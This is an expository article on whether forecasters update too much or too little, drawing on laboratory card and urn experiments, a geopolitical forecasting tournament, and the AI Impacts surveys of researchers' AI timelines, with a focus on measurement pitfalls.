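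The test works again if the forecaster also reports the variance of the date, which measures how spread out the forecast is. The expected squared change in the mean should then equal the expected fall in the variance. For example, the earlier forecaster, who gives a 60% chance of AGI in 2036 and a 40% chance of AGI in 2066, starts with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 × 30² = 216. The mean has a 75% chance of moving three years earlier and a 25% chance of moving nine years later, so the expected squared change is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 81 = 27. The variance falls to 189 in either case, also a drop of 27.

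Most AI forecasters publish a median, which isn't a martingale. Revisions are easier to test when forecasters publish a probability for every year, because a researcher can treat each year as a yes-or-no question and add up movement and uncertainty reduction across the years.

### Making every revision larger or smaller

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, tested directly whether people would have done better if they had made larger or smaller revisions. They kept each person's first forecast on a question and multiplied every later revision by the same factor, from 0.7 to 1.3. They limited the results to between 0% and 100% and computed the Brier score of the last forecast.

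In their illustration, a forecaster goes from 25% to 45% and then down to 9%, revisions of +20 and −36 points. Making each revision 30% larger gives forecasts of 51% and then 4.2%, and making each 30% smaller gives 39% and then 13.8%. Over many questions, a rational forecaster's actual revisions should score better than the larger or smaller ones. If larger revisions would have improved the average score, the forecaster underreacted overall.

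This test is probably the easiest to explain to a forecaster, and its result is in units of accuracy. But a poor first forecast can produce the same result as a poor revision. Suppose someone starts at 20% when the evidence supports 40%, then moves to 40% after news that justifies a 20-point increase. A larger revision would have improved the score, even though the response to the news was the right size. A single factor can also hide opposite mistakes, such as overreacting to rumours and underreacting to solid results.

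Scoring only the last forecast also means that, unless a forecast hits 0% or 100%, the result depends on the distance between the first and last forecasts and not on the path between them. A forecaster can swing back and forth far too much and still finish too close to where they started. That may be why, when Atanasov and colleagues analysed geopolitical forecasts, rescaling suggested slight underreaction while Augenblick and Rabin's measure showed too much movement.

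### What AI data lack

The regression and the rescaling test both need outcomes, so nobody can apply them to AGI forecasts before AGI arrives. The other two tests can be run earlier, but a single question provides little data. On the constant-risk assumption, Metaculus forecasters went from about a 16% chance of AGI by 2033 to 50% in six years. Even in one jump, that would be a movement of only 0.12, or 4% of the minimum that Augenblick and Rabin recommend. And because the probability rose from below 50%, it would be excess movement under their formula, although the usual complaint about these forecasters is that they moved too slowly.

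Plenty of short-term questions about benchmarks, revenue or new models resolve, but the same surprise can determine the outcomes of many of them at once.

Suppose forecasters give each of 20 benchmarks a 50% chance of being solved by the end of the year. The results depend on whether a new training method works, which also has a 50% chance. Each benchmark has a 95% chance of being solved if the method works and a 5% chance if it doesn't, so the 50% forecasts are exactly right. The method works, and 19 of the 20 benchmarks are solved. The chance of 19 or more successes was about 37%, but an analyst who treats the questions as independent will calculate it as about 1 in 50,000 and wrongly conclude that the forecasters badly underreacted to the signs of progress.

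A standard formula converts n correlated questions into an equivalent number of independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two outcomes:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is 0.81, so the 20 questions count as 20/16.4, or about 1.2, independent questions. Even a thousand benchmarks that all depended on the same method would count as only about 1.2. Real AI questions are surely less closely linked than this, but even with a correlation of 0.5, 20 questions count as only about two.

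Researchers normally deal with shared shocks by widening their margins of error. Augenblick and Rabin allow for correlation among forecasts by the same person and among forecasts of the same event, and Bordalo and colleagues allow for it within each forecaster and each period. For AI, grouping by event isn't enough, because one breakthrough affects forecasts of many events. Grouping by period is more appropriate, but a few years of data contain only a handful of periods.

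One trend can dominate even decades of data. Bordalo and colleagues found that professional forecasts of interest rates were too high on average, probably because rates kept falling over the sample period and forecasters adjusted only partly. Such a record makes it hard to tell whether the forecasters always adjust too little or were just unlucky to be forecasting during a long, unexpected decline. A record of AI forecasts made entirely during years of unexpectedly fast progress has the same problem.

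Changes in who responds can look like slow updating. Suppose 100 people all expect AGI in 2060 and never change their minds. Every year, 10 of them leave and 10 newcomers who expect it in 2040 take their places. The group's mean date moves two years earlier every year for a decade, although nobody has revised a forecast. Comparing only people who answered both times avoids this problem. Bordalo and colleagues could check that their results held for such people, but repeated cross-sections like the AI Impacts surveys don't allow this.

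Changes in definition are harder to fix. If a forecaster switches to a weaker definition of AGI one year and back to a stricter one the next, the forecast date moves earlier and then later, which looks like overreaction. Economists face a similar problem even with official statistics, because governments revise GDP figures after publishing them. Bordalo and colleagues therefore compared forecasts with the first published figure and checked that the latest one gave similar results. AI measurements also change after publication, as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 did within weeks, so an AI forecaster's apparent error can depend on which version the researcher uses.

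## What experiments and geopolitical tournaments found about updating

AI forecasts can be checked against few independent outcomes, so what researchers know about how people revise their beliefs comes mainly from laboratory games with chips, cards and balls, and from a four-year tournament on world politics in which hundreds of questions resolved.

### Conservatism

A typical early experiment uses two bags of chips, one with 700 red and 300 blue, the other with 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws chips from it one at a time, puts each one back, and asks participants how likely it is that this is the mostly red bag.

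Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. If eight of 12 chips are red, the four blue chips cancel out four of the red ones. The odds are then (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%.

People usually give a much lower number. Edwards (2013) summed up the research in *Conservatism in human information processing* (first published in 1968), writing that people revise in the right direction and roughly in proportion to Bayes' rule, but not by enough. They need roughly two to five observations to revise as much as they should after one. At that rate, four surplus red chips would take someone to between 66% and 84%. Psychologists call this form of underreaction conservatism.

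Edwards thought the main cause was that people understand what each chip means by itself but are bad at combining the evidence from several chips. If so, a person could react sensibly to each piece of news and still have changed their forecast too little by the end of the year.

In three early experiments, reported in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) found that people were less conservative when each piece of data was less informative. The starting probability and the amount of data made little difference to how conservative they were.

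### Weak and strong signals

Augenblick and colleagues followed that trend to weaker signals. They noticed that a 2019 survey of the field listed over 500 experimental treatments with simple two-way signals, and that the signal was right at least 60% of the time in every one, whereas a lot of real news is weaker than that.

The researchers' own experiment used a green deck and a purple deck. A computer picked one at random and showed the participant a card from it. For example, if 55% of the green deck's cards were diamonds and 55% of the purple deck's were spades, a diamond made it 55% likely that the deck was green. They used 16 levels of reliability, from just above 50% to about 95%, and 500 people gave 3,964 answers to questions of this type.

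To compare the answers with Bayes' rule, they measured the strength of a signal by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. On this scale, two independent cards of equal reliability that point the same way are twice as strong as one. The curve that best fitted the answers was:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The table works out what this implies for someone who starts at 50%.

| Reliability of the card, and correct new belief | New belief on the fitted curve | Perceived strength ÷ true strength |
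|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 72% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.7 |

People overreacted to signals that were less than 64% reliable, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, and underreacted to stronger ones. Nearly all the earlier experiments had used signals above that threshold, which may explain why they kept finding underreaction.

Augenblick and colleagues think people are unsure how strong a signal is, and so treat it as more typical than it is. Consistent with this, people who did better on a short test of careful reasoning, and people who had already played more rounds, were closer to Bayes' rule for both weak and strong signals. The same confusion affected how many cards people bought. When cards were 73% reliable, 81% of participants bought fewer than the three that were worth buying. Most participants bought at least one card when cards were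 only 55% reliable, though none was worth its price.

In another part of the experiment, participants saw three cards at once. They gave the set less weight than a single card with the same information, which supports Edwards's view that people combine evidence badly.

Card games are artificial and the stakes are low, so the researchers also looked at prices from sports betting and from options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody knows the true strength of each piece of market news, so the researchers used the time left until the outcome was known as a stand-in. Today's news is usually weak evidence about where the index will be in three months and strong evidence about where it will be tomorrow. Prices moved more than the gain in certainty justified when the outcome was far off, and tended to move too little when it was near. This matches the laboratory result, although prices also depend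 on how traders feel about risk, and the time left is only a rough guide to the strength of news.

### Detecting a change

In the card experiment, the deck never changes. A forecaster of technology often has the harder problem of deciding whether a surprising result means that the trend itself has changed. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied this problem with two urns, one mostly red and one mostly blue. Every trial began with the red urn. Before each draw, there was a fixed chance that the computer would switch permanently to the blue urn. Participants knew this chance and the contents of both urns.

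Massey and Wu expected people to focus heavily on the balls and too little on the system producing them. Griffin and Tversky had earlier found something similar with coins. If a coin is biased 70% towards either heads or tails, people find four heads in five tosses more convincing evidence of a bias towards heads than 32 heads in 60. The 32 in 60 is actually better evidence, because heads outnumber tails by four rather than three.

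If people respond to a blue ball in much the same way in every setting, they will update relatively too little when changes are common and balls are informative, and relatively too much when changes are rare and balls are noisy. This predicts only a difference between the two settings, so people could underreact in both.

In the first study, 40 students at the University of Chicago watched 18 sequences of 10 balls and, after each ball, gave the probability that the switch had happened. The urns were 60%, 75% or 90% one colour, and the chance of a switch was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% per draw. Massey and Wu compared each revision with the one Bayes' rule would give from the student's own previous answer, so errors in earlier answers didn't count against later revisions.

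The students underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 conditions. When changes were most common and the balls most informative, a blue ball should have raised the typical answer by 23 percentage points, but it raised it by 12. When changes were rarest and the balls least informative, a blue ball should have raised the answer by 5.6 points, but it raised it by 2.2. The shortfall in points was much larger in the first case, as predicted, but it was a little smaller as a share of the correct revision, so these figures alone are not very convincing evidence for the prediction.

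The second study is better evidence because it left equal room for error in every condition. Massey and Wu chose sequences of six balls for which the correct final answer was always about 40%, 50% or 60%. The 32 participants still tended to answer too high when changes were rare and each ball was a noisy signal, and too low when changes were common and each ball was a clear signal. For 29 of the 32, most comparisons between conditions went in the predicted direction.

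In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have switched to predicting blue once the chance of a change of urn passed 50%. In the noisiest and most stable condition, they switched when that chance was 11% on average. In the clearest and least stable condition, they waited until it was 90%.

The form of the answer also mattered. Students who gave probabilities mostly underreacted, while those who predicted colours changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. Massey and Wu suggest that people who give a number may stay too close to their previous one, whereas someone choosing between red and blue can't make a small adjustment. A person who publishes a probability may therefore make different mistakes from a person who announces a change of mind.

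The pattern also appears when people forecast a series of numbers, a task closer to extending a trend in AI. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, a laboratory study of forecasts from past data, people reacted too much to their latest error when the series was stable and too little when it was unstable. These mistakes reduced accuracy more when the series was stable. Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023) describe earlier research on probability judgments as also supporting Massey and Wu's hypothesis.

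### The geopolitical tournament

The largest study of forecast revisions outside the laboratory used data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting competition sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Atanasov and colleagues analysed 481 of the project's questions from 2011 to 2015, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. Half of the questions were open for less than 81 days. The main sample was 515 people who worked alone, couldn't see each other's forecasts, and had revised their forecast on at least 10 questions.

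Atanasov and colleagues measured three habits: how many different forecasts a person makes on a question, including the first (frequency), the average size of the changes between them (magnitude), and how often the person re-enters the same number (confirmation). On average, people made 2.0 forecasts per question and changed their forecasts by 20 percentage points at a time, and 19% of their entries were confirmations.

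These habits were stable across questions. The researchers repeatedly split each person's questions into two random halves and compared them. The correlation between halves was 0.98 for frequency, 0.79 for magnitude and 0.83 for confirmation, all higher than the 0.75 for accuracy.

They then used people's updating habits on one half of the questions to predict their accuracy on the other half. People who revised often were more accurate, as were people who revised in small steps. They split the sample into the four groups shown in the table at the median frequency (1.6 forecasts per question) and the median step (19 points). These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, twice the scale in the earlier examples, so a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

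| Steps | Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Lower calibration error is better, as is higher discrimination, which measures how well people separated events that happened from events that didn't. Discrimination accounted for about 85% of the gap between the best and worst groups. So the small, frequent updaters did better mostly because they were better at telling which events would happen, not just because the large, infrequent updaters were overconfident.

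Confirmation mattered less. By itself, it had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04 with the Brier score on the other half of the questions). It predicted slightly worse accuracy only once the researchers controlled for frequency and magnitude, because people who confirm often also tend to revise often, which is associated with better accuracy. With the other habits held at their averages, someone who confirmed 37% of the time would have a predicted Brier score of 0.37, against 0.35 for someone who almost never did. The difference was larger for step size, with a predicted score of 0.39 for someone whose steps were 31 points and 0.33 for someone whose steps were 10.

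Superforecasters, who had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season, showed the same pattern more strongly. The 175 in the study made 5.1 forecasts per question, with an average step of 11 points. They had also received training and worked in teams, so skill alone may not explain the difference. Among superforecasters, small steps were linked to accuracy about as strongly as in the main sample. The link between frequent updating and accuracy was about a third weaker and could have been due to chance, which suggests that revising a fifth or sixth time helps less than revising a second time.

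### Why small steps go with accuracy

One possible explanation is that splitting a move from 30% to 70% into four updates makes each update smaller. But the correlation between update frequency and magnitude was only −0.26, so they are mostly separate habits.

Small steps and frequent updates also predicted accuracy at different times. People who took small steps made much better first forecasts than others, but most of that advantage had gone by their last forecast. Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no better than other people's, but their last ones were clearly better. Frequent updaters also clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness. People who took small steps had none of these advantages, but they did better on tests of reasoning.

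Good forecasters took small steps because they were already close to what the evidence supported, so Atanasov and colleagues warn against telling forecasters to make smaller revisions. If the evidence on a question eventually supports 80%, a forecaster who started at 70% needs to move 10 points, and one who started at 40% needs to move 40. If the second forecaster moves only 10 points, they end up at 50% and do worse than if they had moved the full 40. When the researchers shrank everyone's revisions by up to 30%, the Brier scores of the last forecasts got worse by up to 4%.

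The training results point the same way. The project randomly assigned about half of its forecasters to an hour of training each season, which improved accuracy by roughly 8–10%. Trained forecasters made smaller updates, averaging 19 points rather than 22. They also revised about 15% more often, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that smaller updates accounted for 29% of the gain in accuracy, with a margin of error from 9% to 55%.

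That estimate assumes that nothing else both reduced step size and improved accuracy. A better first forecast would do both, and the training taught people to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened before). It didn't teach them to take small steps. The simplest explanation is probably that trained forecasters made better first forecasts and so needed smaller updates.

### Too much movement and slightly too little revision

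When Atanasov and colleagues made every revision larger or smaller after the fact, they found slight underreaction. Larger revisions would have improved the final forecasts of 65% of people, smaller revisions would have helped 25%, and no change they tried would have helped the other 10%. But making everyone's revisions 20–30% larger would have improved the average score by only about 0.3%.

Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasters updated too much. They used 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people on 291 events from 2011 to 2014, and treated each event's outcome as the person's final belief. Forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and 64% of people had excess movement.

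Augenblick and Rabin considered whether careless reporting could explain the excess movement. Forecasts near 50% would have to be randomly off by about 13 percentage points, which they thought implausibly high. Excess movement also persisted in the same people. Among those who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of the year was 0.71. But consistently careless people would also show persistent excess movement, so this doesn't rule out noise.

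The two teams' different samples can't be the main explanation, because Atanasov and colleagues also found too much movement when they applied the movement test to their own 515 forecasters. The excess came mostly from people who made large updates, while those who made small updates moved close to the correct amount.

The results are compatible because only the movement test counts changes that are later reversed. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, moves to 70% on a worthless rumour, and returns to 50% when someone denies it. They then get solid news that justifies 80%, since the event happens in 80% of such cases, but they move only to 75%.

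| Step | Movement |
|---|---|
| Rumour: 50% → 70% | 0.040 |
| Denial: 70% → 50% | 0.040 |
| Solid news: 50% → 75% | 0.0625 |
| Outcome: 75% → 100% or 0% | 0.1625 on average |
| Total | 0.305 |

The initial uncertainty was 0.25, so this forecaster moved 22% too much. Yet their last forecast was too cautious. If all three revisions had been 20% larger, the forecasts would have been 74%, 50% and exactly 80%. The last forecast would have been better, and the two revisions caused by the rumour would still have cancelled out.

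The example also shows why the gain from larger steps can be so small. Moving from 75% to 80% improves the expected Brier score by only 1.5%, because the penalty for being slightly off is the square of a small number.

The card experiment would lead one to expect forecasters to overreact to rumours and underreact to solid news. Another explanation involves only one fault, which is that forecasters may give too little weight to their earlier view, for instance because they have forgotten some of the reasons behind it. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who saw a series of signals, each right 75% of the time. Those who gave their previous belief 95% of its proper weight at each step moved 14% too much. Such forecasters also end up too uncertain, so larger steps away from their first forecast would tend to help them.

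Nobody has shown which explanation is right for the tournament, and both may be. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* describes three experiments that measured how much each person ignored the starting probability and how much they underused new evidence. Most people did the first, many did the second, and doing one was only weakly related to doing the other. A forecaster could plausibly undervalue both their old view and the latest news.

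The evidence for slight underreaction is also weaker than the 65% figure suggests. The researchers chose the best adjustment for each person after the outcomes were known, so luck alone would make some adjustment look helpful for almost everyone. But luck should have divided people roughly evenly between larger and smaller steps, and the actual split was 65% to 25%.

Part of the underreaction may have been a failure to lower forecasts as deadlines approached. On 73% of the questions, timing mattered and the status quo held. People who entered a forecast and forgot about it would have ended with a forecast that was too high on many of these questions, even if they had interpreted all the news correctly.

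Combining many people's forecasts may remove much of the excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin found only about 5% too much movement in prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, and about 1% after they dropped the smallest trades. The bets were on sports matches, so they are only loosely comparable to political forecasts. Still, the result is a reason to expect a Metaculus community prediction to look steadier than the individual forecasts it combines.

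### What should carry over to AI

The finding most likely to carry over to AI forecasting is that whether people update too much or too little depends on the evidence. This pattern appeared with cards, in betting and in share options, and a closely related one appeared in urn experiments. AI forecasters get a steady supply of weak signals, such as rumours, demonstrations and single benchmark scores, and occasionally a strong one. The laboratory results suggest that they will overreact to the weak signals and underreact to the strong ones. A forecaster could then change their AGI date every month and still update too slowly when the pace of progress really changes.

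Forecasters of AI usually don't know how reliable their evidence is, and it is less clear how people update in that situation. In a small part of the card experiment, the card was equally likely to be almost worthless or about 81% reliable. The correct answer was about 66%, and participants gave 61% or 62% on average. Doubts about reliability may therefore push people towards underreaction, at least for evidence of moderate strength.

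Massey and Wu's result is harder to apply because it depends on how often trends in AI change. Their participants knew the chance of a switch, while AI forecasters have to guess it from a short history. Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast, which relied on an outdated rule of thumb, looks like underreaction to a change of trend. The brief gloom of late 2025 looks more like overreaction to noise in a fairly stable trend. Both fit the urn experiments, but an observer can say so only in hindsight, knowing whether the trend had changed.

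The advantage of frequent updating in the tournament seems fairly likely to carry over to AI forecasting, because AI news arrives quickly and a forecast left untouched for a year has probably missed something. The typical size of the updates probably doesn't carry over. An 11-point update suited elite forecasters who could start from decent base rates on questions that lasted a few months. AGI forecasters have no earlier AGIs from which to calculate a base rate, so their first forecasts are likely to be worse, and a good forecaster may need larger updates to correct them.

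Atanasov and colleagues similarly say their findings may not apply where large shifts are much more common, such as in professional sport and drug trials, where a few highly informative results arrive one at a time. A major AI release with a full set of test results is more like a drug trial than a slow change in public opinion. The researchers think gradual events are unlikely to explain their results, because the tournament also covered upheavals such as the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis.

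Their own breakdown by type of question is less reassuring. On questions where timing mattered and the status quo held, small steps clearly predicted accuracy. On the remaining 27%, which included the questions where something changed, the relationship was only a third as strong and could have been zero. Frequent revision predicted accuracy about equally well on both. Only 165 people had answered enough of the second kind of question to be included, so the weaker result for small steps may be due to chance. But the status quo is likely to change on many of the AI questions that people care about.

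## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts asked AI researchers almost the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The year by which their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between the first two surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the second and third. The surveys give less support than these dates suggest to the idea that researchers ignored the evidence for six years and then caught up all at once.

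### Who answered, and what they were asked

The first two surveys went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal. About 17% of the people contacted took part in 2022 and 15% in 2023. The 2016 rate was somewhat higher, according to Grace's *FAQ* (2025). These rates would matter most if people with strong views about AI were more likely to answer. But the invitations described the topic only vaguely, and only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive.

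Some respondents forecast HLMI, which is defined by tasks. Others forecast the "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions asked what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Grace and colleagues give these combined forecasts:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
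| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| 10% chance of full automation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers about full automation | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The 2016 counts include some invalid answers, and the paper's main text gives 2136 instead of 2138 for full automation that year.

### Six years with almost no change

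The surveys can be read as evidence that researchers update too slowly. Language models improved greatly between 2016 and 2022, yet the forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the date in the next survey was 13 years earlier. Perhaps researchers already had the evidence but took it seriously only once it was widely discussed.

Forecasters can revise their views even if the date they give stays the same. If the yearly chance were constant, the median would have moved from 2061 to 2067 because time had passed. The 2016 answers roughly fit a constant chance. A 50% chance within 45 years would imply a 10% chance within 7 years, and respondents gave 9 years. So the 2060 forecast was about seven years earlier than it would have been without a revision.

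The other three dates in the table moved later between 2016 and 2022. The 50% date for full automation moved 26 years later, 20 years more than a constant risk would explain, and then moved 48 years earlier. People who absorb good news slowly should keep moving towards earlier dates, so this reversal doesn't look like underreaction. The reversal may not mean much, however, because fewer than 100 people answered that question in 2016.

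The one-year change in the HLMI date is also less precise than it looks. Among respondents who gave years rather than probabilities, the typical wait for HLMI fell by 12.5 years between 2022 and 2023 (95% confidence interval: 7.6 to 17.4 years). The earlier surveys received far fewer answers, so the true change between 2016 and 2022 could easily have been several years in either direction.

Progress up to 2022 may also not have been faster than researchers had expected, in which case they had little reason to revise their forecasts. The share of respondents who said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it fell from 67% in 2016 to 56% in 2022. They may have missed what was happening elsewhere in AI, but these answers don't suggest that they saw a dramatic acceleration and refused to change their forecasts. Even if every researcher updated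 correctly, the average forecast could have moved slowly because each had seen only part of the evidence.

### Was the 2023 shift too large?

The median forecast for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier in fourteen months, but the change in probability was fairly modest. With a constant yearly risk, the 2022 respondents' median of 2060 implies about a 37% chance of HLMI by 2047. The 2023 respondents gave 50%. To justify that change, the news between the surveys had to be a little less than twice as likely if HLMI was coming by 2047 as if it wasn't. By Carlsmith's limit, a rational forecaster at 37% could have had up to a nearly three-in-four chance of reaching 50% at some point.

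The 48-year shift for full automation is no larger than the HLMI shift on this measure. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2116, and the 2022 median of 2164 implies about a 37% chance by that date. The median wait fell by about a third for both milestones, from 37 to 24 years for HLMI and from 142 to 93 years for full automation. Researchers would have given roughly these answers if they had decided that AI would progress about one and a half times as fast as they had thought.

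That could still have been an overreaction. Researchers who already knew the language models behind ChatGPT should have learned less from its release than the public did. There were also two widely publicised open letters about AI risk and a burst of government activity that year, but neither is much evidence about how fast the technology will improve.

Some forecasts moved much more than others, whereas general excitement might have moved them all by similar proportions. Among people who gave years, the typical predicted wait for AI to write a bestselling novel or story fell by six years, and the wait for good answers to questions with no settled answer fell by five. The waits for beating the best StarCraft players, beating professional testers at Atari games and assembling LEGO hardly changed. The wait for a machine that could replace AI researchers fell by 22 years, while the wait for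 one that could replace truck drivers stayed about the same.

This is roughly how informed people should respond to a breakthrough in language models. One exception is that the expected wait for a robot that can outrun the best humans over five kilometres also fell, by 3.5 years. Only seven of the 32 changes in task forecasts were statistically significant at the 5% level, though chance alone would produce only one or two.

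A later survey would help show whether respondents overreacted in 2023, because an overreaction should tend to reverse. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace described its results as "coming soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. If the 2024 forecasts returned to the 2050s, that would support the view that respondents had overreacted, although it could also mean that progress had disappointed people in the meantime.

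### Survey effects compared with the shift

Each survey drew a new sample (although a 2019 survey recontacted some earlier respondents), so in principle the whole 13-year shift could have come from changes in who answered.

A change in who responded seems unlikely to explain most of the shift in HLMI dates between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, the dates given by people who had published only at the newly added venues differed from the rest by only about three months. Time in the field made no significant difference either, so an influx of newcomers isn't a good explanation. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia, about 39% of those whose region was known, did expect HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. But even if nobody in the 2022 survey had studied in Asia, the change in respondents would explain only about four years of the shift.

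The wording of the questions had much larger effects:

| Comparison | Difference in the 50% date |
|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 and 2022 surveys | 1 year |
| HLMI in 2016, combined forecast and median answer in years | 5 years |
| HLMI, 2022 and 2023 surveys | 13 years |
| HLMI in 2023, asking for years and asking for probabilities | 17 years |
| HLMI and full automation in 2023 | 69 years |

The 2016 figures differ by five years because they summarise the survey in two ways. Grace and colleagues got 2061 by combining the curves fitted to everyone's answers. The 2056 figure is the median answer, 40 years away, from people asked to name a year. Part of the difference comes from question wording, because the 2056 figure leaves out people who gave probabilities. Comparing 2056 with the next survey's combined figure of 2060 would suggest that researchers had moved their forecasts four years later,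 but the combined forecasts moved one year earlier.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tested how much such choices change the forecast from the 2023 data. Replacing the fitted gamma curves with ones that pass exactly through each person's answers made little difference. Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean changed the spread of the forecast considerably, but hardly moved the year in which it reached 50%. Pooling the answers about HLMI and full automation mattered far more, and gave a 50% year of 2073.

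A method that stays the same in every survey can make all the dates too early or too late without creating a shift between them. This can be checked against the raw answers, which involve no fitted curves and don't mix the two wordings. People asked for a year put the 50% point 40 years away in 2016 (2056) and 20 years away in 2023 (2043). People asked for probabilities gave HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years in 2016 and within 20 years in 2023, which also moves the date from 2056 to 2043. The answers are suspiciously round numbers, but each wording shows a 13-year shift over the seven years, close to the 14 years in the combined forecasts.

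So the shift towards earlier dates is probably real, but it is much less clear what researchers believed before and after it. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the 2023 date for full automation is 69 years later than the date for HLMI. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before forecasting full automation, people considered four particular occupations, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap.

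Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on this undefined or unstable, since it depends so heavily on the question asked. If so, there is no single starting forecast, and it is hard to say how far researchers should have revised their forecasts. Readers rarely see this problem. Of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey that Adamczewski checked, seven reported at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the earlier one, for HLMI.

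### What happened to the near-term forecasts

The surveys also asked when particular tasks would be feasible for AI, some of which it has since achieved. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to try. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* judged which of 32 tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. It compared the results with what the 2016 respondents had expected to be feasible after five and a half years, which allowed a year for the work.

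| Median 2016 forecast | Achieved by February 2023 | Not achieved by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible within 5.5 years (8 tasks) | 4: grouping unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists, answering factual questions, winning at poker | 4: StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari after 20 minutes of practice, folding laundry |
| Feasible later (24 tasks) | 6: making video from a new angle, transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, explaining game moves | 18 |

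AI had achieved ten tasks, while the forecasts implied about nine. Progress was faster than expected in language and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Some of the apparent delays may have occurred because laboratories had little reason to spend much time on tasks such as playing Angry Birds.

The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Multiplying every wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. So as a group, the 2016 respondents were neither clearly too slow nor clearly too fast in their expectations. But this result is fragile. After a commenter pointed out that a new version of Microsoft's Bing could probably write a good school essay, the author calculated that counting this task as achieved would worsen the score to 0.24. The tasks also aren't independent, because one advance in language models can achieve several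 of them at once.

If AI had kept roughly to the 2016 schedule, the 2022 respondents had little reason to move their HLMI forecasts much earlier. By mid-2022 they had seen less progress than this count includes, because ChatGPT, which came out a few months after they answered, raised the count.

The 2022 task forecasts look worse. A commenter who had gone through the data complained that respondents still placed several tasks about five years away, including some that ChatGPT did within months and at least one that AI had clearly done already. The post's author agreed that the experts seemed poorly informed about recent developments. By the author's rough reading of the data, the median forecast for answering open-ended questions was about ten years away in 2016 and three years away in 2022. The predicted date therefore moved only from 2026 to 2025, but AI could do the task by early 2023.

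This is probably the best evidence of underreaction in the surveys. The correct wait for a task that AI can already do is zero, so we can spot the error without deciding how much a piece of news should have changed the forecast. But some tasks came with strict conditions, and people disagreed about whether AI had met them. One AI Impacts researcher thought the sorting and Python tasks specified methods that the successful systems didn't use. Respondents may also have assumed that nobody would ask them to forecast something that had already happened.

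Grace and colleagues report that, of 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. Some delay is reasonable for tasks that AI still couldn't do, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop worker, but it is harder to defend for language tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, and the average change was one year earlier. That is much smaller than the 13-year shift for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but most of the tasks were expected in less than ten years. Since fourteen months had also passed between the surveys, the average expected wait fell by more than two years, perhaps a fifth or more of its length.

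Forecasts for mathematics were particularly poor. The median 2016 respondent gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, by 2051. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a comparable contest for school students. Even in 2023, researchers expected AI to write a bestseller about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. A group can therefore predict roughly how many tasks AI will achieve over six years and still be wrong by decades about an important one.

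### Is human-level AI always 15 to 25 years away?

Critics of AI forecasts have long said that experts always place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to be exciting but too far off to check soon. People usually trace the claim to Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who collected decades of published predictions. If it were true of these surveys, the expected date should have moved about one year later each year.

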